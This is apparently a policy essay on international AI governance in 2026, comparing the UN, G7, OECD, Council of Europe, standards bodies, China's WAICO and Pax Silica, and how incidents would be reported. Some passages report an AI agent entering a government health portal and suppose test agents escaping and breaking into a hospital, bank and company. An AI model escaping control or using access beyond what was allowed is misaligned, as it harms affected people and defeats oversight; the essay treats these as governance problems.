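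The hosts' final declaration is a political appeal without firm financial promises. Guterres wants initial pledges of about $3 billion for a fund to build AI capacity, but the declaration names no donors. The UN already supports a network of 27 training centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The organisers had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend, but there is no evidence that either government has committed to the framework.

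### Whether the UN is the right place

The best argument for a UN role is that nearly every country is a member. A model trained in California can cause damage in a country outside the G7. Australia, for example, learned in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal. Rules made by a handful of governments may not cover such cases, and other countries have less reason to follow rules they didn't help write. Guterres claims that the UN's broad membership gives it the legitimacy to lead.

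Legitimacy also has practical uses. A global system for sharing incident reports would work better with 190 countries than with 20. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that the UN should concentrate on problems that national or regional rules can't solve, such as monitoring incidents. Poorer countries also take part in technical work at the ITU, a UN agency. At the June meeting of the ITU group that writes its security standards, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries the World Bank counts as clients.

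The UN's slowness is a serious weakness. The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, and the panel presented its first findings 22 months later. If open-weight models trail the leaders by seven months at most on hacking, they could have caught up with a leading model three times in that period. The UN's talks on autonomous weapons are a worse precedent, since they began in 2014, have produced no treaty, and will now continue until 2028. But some UN work moves faster. The same ITU group went from eight projects on AI agents to 25 in a year, and the panel took only two months to publish its assessment of the Hugging Face attack.

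Rivalry between the United States and China is harder to overcome. Chatham House concludes that the Dialogue can't bind either country or compete with the groups that each is building, including China's new organisation for AI cooperation. During the week of the general debate, the two countries made a narrow agreement on AI incidents. It may do more than a UN declaration to prevent a misunderstanding between them, but it doesn't include other countries. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the two new bodies, thinks anything beyond blunt discussion would require persuading Washington to trust the UN, which he calls "an extremely uphill task".

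The UN also can't enforce what it recommends. Nighat Dad, who has advised it on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few developers and their home governments can slow AI down. People from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sit on an AI commission that the ITU set up in July, but Oweke complains that developers call for international action without taking any meaningful part in the UN's discussions of it.

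These objections rule out a UN inspectorate for frontier models in the near future, since it would need American and Chinese consent. They are much weaker against common terms, incident reports and local testing, which other countries can begin without the United States or China. If those countries also required independent tests for market access, they would have some influence over foreign developers. The EU has the clearest means of doing this because it already has a law and a large market. A UN framework could help smaller countries ask for the same information, though it couldn't force a company to sell to them under those conditions.

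The General Assembly plans an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, to build support before the next Global Dialogue, which takes place at UN headquarters in New York in May 2027, a month before the Swiss summit. Oweke expects member states to review the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue in 2027 or 2028, which would be the only formal chance to strengthen them. Governments can start negotiating a convention before the review, because any member state can propose a resolution at any time.

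## Who does what among the international bodies

A UN convention on AI safeguards would enter a field where six bodies, or groups of bodies, already share most of the international work on advanced AI. No government planned how they should divide that work. In this table, "leads" means the others mostly use or respond to that body's work, and a dash means it does little or nothing. The ITU belongs to the UN but is listed here with the standards bodies.

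| Function | G7 | OECD | Summits and testing network | Council of Europe | Standards bodies | UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Contributes | Leads | Contributes | Contributes | Contributes | Contributes |
| Scientific assessment | – | Contributes | Shares the lead | – | – | Shares the lead |
| Codes for developers | Leads | Contributes | Contributes | – | – | – |
| Company reporting | Contributes | Leads | Contributes | – | – | – |
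| Model testing | – | – | Leads | – | Contributes | – |
| Technical standards | – | – | Contributes | – | Leads | – |
| Binding rights duties | – | – | – | Leads, but treaty not in force | – | – |
| Capacity-building | – | Contributes | – | – | Contributes | Leads |
| Verification and enforcement | – | – | – | – | – | – |

A body can lead on a task without having much power. The G7, for example, leads on codes for developers, but its code is voluntary. More bodies work on definitions than on any other task in the table, yet governments still have no common definition of a frontier model.

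The bottom row is empty because none of these bodies can inspect or penalise a developer. The Security Council could order governments to act, but only if the United States and China consented. The EU's AI Office has powers over developers, though only under EU law.

Some other gaps have closed since 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions in a similar table and identifies existing international efforts for only three: building consensus on risks, setting standards, and controlling inputs through limits on chip exports. Governments have since added joint testing and company reporting, but there is still no international effort to monitor compliance.

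### How each body got its job

The G7 finished its code quickly, in about five months, because the group is small. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that its members had jurisdiction over many of the leading developers and saw the problem in broadly similar ways. The Council of Europe, which has many more members and had to agree on a binding text, took five years to get from its first study to a treaty that countries could sign.

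Trade talks show how much a larger number of parties can slow agreement. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*). The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the later round also covered services and patents.

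Mandates explain other parts of the table. The Council of Europe exists to protect human rights, so it wrote a treaty about rights and left out national defence. The OECD is good at collecting and comparing information from its members but has little power to bind anyone. The UN's emphasis on capacity-building comes from its member states. Tanner and colleagues report that, in more than 1,500 written submissions to the organisers before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

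The rest came about as one body passed work to another. In 2016 Japan proposed that the G7's digital ministers study "networked AI". The ministers passed the project to the OECD, which developed it into the 2019 principles, and the G20 then drew on those. The Hiroshima code also went from the G7 to the OECD, but according to Kerry and colleagues, it was based on voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from leading developers.

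The scientific panel took the longest to set up. Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI in 2018. The United States blocked it at the G7 the following year, so negotiations moved to the OECD, and in 2020 the proposal became the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly ran projects. The UN created its panel in 2025, seven years after the first proposal. By then, the review that Britain commissioned at Bletchley had become an established annual report, so two bodies share the lead on scientific assessment.

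Handing work to another body works well when that body has permanent staff and the job is mostly technical, but it can't create legal authority. The G7 had no power to require companies to report, so it could ask the OECD to collect their reports but couldn't give it the power to demand them.

### An intrusion in three countries

Suppose the July 2026 break-in had reached further. A Californian developer is testing agents, which escape and enter the networks of an American software company, a German hospital and a Kenyan bank. They copy personal records and shut down the hospital's admissions system for a day, but nobody is hurt.

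The victims would have to report first. EU data-protection law generally gives the hospital 72 hours to report a personal data breach to its regulator, and Kenyan law sets a similar limit for the bank. But they could report only what they knew. The hospital's staff might see that someone had used a stolen password but have no way to tell that the intruder was an AI agent taking a test in California. Only the developer could connect that break-in to the other two.

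Whom the developer would have to tell depends on the place:

- **European Union.** If its model carries systemic risk, the developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55. The Code of Practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This assumes that the Act covers a model before its release, which is still in dispute.
- **California.** The state's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer counts only if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely. On these facts, the developer might have nothing to report to the state.
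- **Kenya.** Its parliament has a bill on AI but had not passed it by July 2026, so no AI law would require the developer to tell anyone there.

The international texts would add very little. The Hiroshima code recommends that developers share information about incidents, but they can decline. The OECD has defined an incident and proposed a reporting format, but no company has to send it a report. Under the Council of Europe's treaty, governments would exchange information about such risks "as appropriate", but the treaty isn't in force, and neither Kenya nor the United States is a party to it.

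In this example, only the Commission could use an AI law to compel the developer to answer questions about its model, and it could fine the developer for refusing. American prosecutors could demand evidence if they opened a criminal case. Kenyan prosecutors could ask the American authorities for help, but that is slow and the Americans would have to agree. The Kenyan government could threaten to keep the developer's products out of the country, but that would probably worry Kenyan customers more than the developer.

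None of these texts clearly requires the Commission to forward the developer's report to a country outside the EU, such as Kenya. The actual events of 2026 fit this pattern, since the Commission heard from the developers early and Australia heard late.

The definition of an incident also matters. The OECD's definition covers disruption of critical infrastructure, so the hospital's lost day would count as an incident under it, but probably not under California's. A country that relied on California's reports could conclude that nothing had happened. New York and California have coordinated on how to define incidents, according to Tanner and colleagues, but that doesn't help Kenya much.

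### China's new organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia. By mid-August, 38 countries had signed, none of them in the G7 or EU.

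WAICO's terms are formally egalitarian. Сытник explains in *Интеллектуальное большинство* that each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. She sits on an expert council on Russia and the BRICS countries, so she has no obvious reason to be hostile, but she lists several weaknesses. WAICO has no permanent independent scientific body, although it intends to help align technical standards. It can accept money from governments, companies and individuals, with no limit on any donor's share and no compulsory public register of gifts. Members settle disputes by consultation. WAICO is based in Shanghai and deals only with civilian AI.

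WAICO would therefore add to the table's capacity-building and standards rows and leave the bottom row empty. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China wants it to focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in developing countries. Guterres welcomed it in Shanghai as a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

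Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called the launch more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and complained that few African countries had joined. The complaint about African membership looks wrong, since by AsiaOne's figures a third of the original signatories were African, and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania joined two weeks later. The criticism about optics is harder to dismiss. Some participants thought China had so far built more capacity abroad by releasing open-weight models, which it could do without an organisation, than through diplomatic commitments.

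It isn't clear that WAICO legally exists yet. China became the first country to ratify the agreement in November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). The Russian government accepted it on 18 November, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as both the day the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree accepting it, so the date may apply only to Russia.

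### Pax Silica and the US–China channel

The American counterpart is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Its declaration isn't binding. Ten partners, including Germany, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the EU, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The State Department then called for proposals, expecting to fund three projects at between $1 million and $50 million each. The projects begin with a pilot in Panama's ports to speed up shipments of chips and minerals by verifying where they came from.

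Pax Silica doesn't fit the table because it isn't mainly about model safety. It comes closest to the function that Ho and colleagues called controlling inputs. Tanner and colleagues report that several experts wondered what it offers its members, since it has no public roadmap. Many signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, after a US government directive in June took two of those models offline.

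The two groupings compete most directly over access to AI models. In the week of the Évian summit, G7 governments discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models while China promoted cheap or free ones that anyone can download, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). Kazakhstan has joined both groupings, but Сытник writes that the US government has drafted a warning that members of Pax Silica could lose their place if they join the Chinese organisation. Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica, was still considering China's invitation. If the US government carries out the threat, smaller countries may have to choose a supplier before anyone has agreed on safety rules for what they buy.

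The United States and China also deal with each other directly. The UN panel's preliminary report attributes about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and about 15% to China. An agreement between the two would therefore cover most of the machines that can train a frontier model. Until 2026 their cooperation was tentative and mostly about avoiding accidental conflict involving autonomous weapons, according to Kerry and colleagues. In May 2026 the two countries said they would work together on guardrails for AI but released few details.

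In September, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, Axios reported. The US calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in its announcement, while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

A direct channel could be valuable if an American agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing had to decide quickly whether it was under attack. It would not help the German hospital or the Kenyan bank, because neither country's government takes part. It does, however, involve American and Chinese cooperation on a specific problem. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September without such cooperation, for example on how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model.

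### The case for and against one central body

Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked in 2020 whether AI needed a central international organisation. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised because the World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most of it, while environmental governance is spread across hundreds of separate treaties.

A central body has more political power than several separate ones. The WTO, for example, became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. A central body also saves effort, because governments and charities can send people to one place. Separate bodies can work against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged industry to switch to gases that turned out to harm the climate, and governments took decades to fix this.

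Central bodies take a long time to set up and are hard to change afterwards, and a company or government that captures one controls everything that body oversees. They also have to trade strict rules for wide membership, because more countries will join if less is required of them. For example, negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement removed most of its legal obligations so that the American president could join without Senate approval.

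Their last two considerations could favor either a central body or separate ones. Countries can "forum-shop", taking an issue to whichever body suits them, which may break a deadlock or weaken the result. Separate bodies also sometimes learn to coordinate by themselves, as regional trade agreements eventually did. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body would be good but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Until there was a good design, they wanted researchers to track whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to.

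The trade-off between how many countries join an agreement and how much it requires of them has held up well. China signed the declaration at Bletchley, which required nothing specific, but not the governments' statement on risk thresholds at Seoul. The Council of Europe let each country decide how to apply its treaty to private companies. The concern about the demands of taking part has also held up. In about six weeks in the summer of 2026, a government that wanted to follow AI diplomacy needed people at the UN Dialogue, two other UN events in Geneva and the Shanghai conference, and also had to follow the G7. Barbados can't staff all of these as the United States can.

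Central bodies can be slow, but the UN panel produced its brief on the Hugging Face attack quickly because its job was narrow and its members didn't need governments to approve the text. The panel's design affected its speed more than its centralisation did, much as Cihon and colleagues suspected.

Results since 2020 are mixed on the three tests of conflict, coordination and gaps. Outright conflict is fairly rare, although ISO and the EU define risk differently. Coordination has improved, for example through the merger of the OECD's AI work with the Global Partnership on AI. The bodies have filled some gaps on their own, such as the lack of joint testing, but not those that would require a powerful government to give something up.

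### Four institutions proposed in 2023

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, described four possible institutions. Another co-author, Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

The first body Ho and colleagues proposed was a commission to build scientific consensus, modelled on the UN's climate panel. The UN now has such a body in its scientific panel on AI, which follows the climate panel's rule against prescribing policy, as the paper had suggested. Ho and colleagues also warned that politics could interfere and that the science was thin. A recent climate assessment was written by 234 scientists drawing on 14,000 papers, whereas the AI panel has 40 members. The American demand for a vote on the AI panel's members bore out the warning about politics, though the panel has continued to work.

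The second was a governance organisation that would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance. Nobody has set it up. It might work without a powerful inspectorate if governments refused AI from uncertified countries, much as countries close their airspace to flights from places that fail international aviation standards. The risk of losing access gives airlines and their governments a strong reason to meet those standards. The proposals at the Barbados summit to make safety a condition of market access are similar, but they would need a certificate that most buyers trusted, and testers can't yet measure the best models well enough to issue one.

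The third body Ho and colleagues proposed was a collaborative that would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, perhaps as a reward for accepting safety rules. They recognised that it might also spread dangerous capabilities. China's new organisation and the American offer to trusted partners both promise access, but neither makes it conditional on accepting common safety rules.

The fourth was a joint safety research project, similar to CERN, the physics laboratory. The testing network does a little of this when its members run joint exercises, but it has no shared laboratory. Its access to models depends on what developers allow, which is one of the difficulties the paper predicted.

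*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and proposes both an international agency and a treaty on chips. The agency would certify each country's rules for frontier developers, and countries without a certificate couldn't import advanced chips. Few companies can make the best chips, so chips would be the physical bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI lacked. Pax Silica includes many of the countries that the scheme would need, but its members haven't tied the supply of chips to safety. China would probably see the scheme as an extension of the American export controls it already resents.

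### Barriers, and the argument for a network

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) argued in *Global AI governance* that the search for a new institution was a distraction. They described two layers of obstacles. The first is rivalry between governments, which see AI as a source of wealth and military power and have no higher authority to guarantee that a competitor will keep its word. The second is that the institutions meant to ease such problems have overlapping mandates and too many members to agree easily.

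Roberts and colleagues were also sceptical of using earlier international bodies as models for AI. The IAEA gained substantial powers only after the non-proliferation treaty, when governments broadly agreed that nuclear weapons could destroy them, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change built on decades of scientific cooperation. AI had neither that level of agreement nor that history of cooperation. They preferred to strengthen the loose set of existing bodies, which they called a "weak regime complex", and suggested the OECD as a temporary source of expert guidance, ideally with a mandate from the G20 so that China would accept it.

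Much of this was right. They expected countries to be slow to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty, and it still isn't in force. They saw signs of separate Chinese and Western systems forming, and both now have organisations. They were too pessimistic about a UN source of expertise, which governments created the following year despite American resistance. The OECD did become a hub, but its mandate came from the G7, which left China outside, as they had hoped to avoid.

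Kerry and colleagues were more optimistic in 2025, comparing international AI governance to the internet, where data takes another path if one cable fails. They argued that with many bodies at work, no single failure stops everything, and small groups can try ideas that larger ones later adopt. Meta and Microsoft are donors to the Brookings Institution, which published the essay, and a large company might well prefer many weak overseers to one strong one. But the argument doesn't depend on who funded it, and events have confirmed part of it. The OECD kept collecting company reports after the G7 leaders' silence at Évian, and the testing network kept running tests under its new name.

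The comparison with the internet is weaker on compliance. The internet's technical rules largely enforce themselves because a company that ignores them can't connect, but an AI developer can ignore a safety standard and still sell its model. A network of bodies also can't do something that none of its members can do, and in the Kenyan example no member has to pass on the report. Kerry and colleagues accept that AI raises much wider policy questions than the internet's technical rules, and that the internet spread harmful information as efficiently as everything else.

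### Anchors and hooks

The most recent scheme, Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, published with Microsoft, offers three tools meant to make the network easier to use. The "stack" sorts documents from the most abstract, such as declarations of principle, to the most technical, such as industry standards. The "map" plots them against subjects like transparency or safety, which shows where there are many laws and no standards, or the reverse. The third tool identifies "anchors", which other documents build on, and "hooks", which connect an anchor to another subject or level.

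*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Hiroshima reporting framework is an anchor for documents on managing risk, and becomes a hook when someone links it to the transparency duties in the EU AI Act. A company could then reuse much of its Hiroshima report when it deals with the EU. This would save small firms effort on paperwork, which they could put into the precautions instead.

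Experts who discussed the scheme in April 2026 liked it but warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many documents count as foundations that the term "anchor" loses its meaning. They thought the OECD's principles and definition of AI came closest to a universal anchor. They also wanted someone to keep the map up to date, since the scheme's stack had grown from 8 layers to 15 between 2020 and 2025.

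The scheme helps most where two texts require nearly the same thing in different words. It can't create an obligation that neither text contains, and a set of voluntary documents could be fully compatible while the bottom row of the table stayed empty. Incident reporting has both problems, differing wording and a missing obligation. The EU, California and New York could link their reporting forms to the OECD's definition, so that one report would serve all three. The Commission's staff could then send the same report to Nairobi, but governments would still have to agree to make this mandatory.
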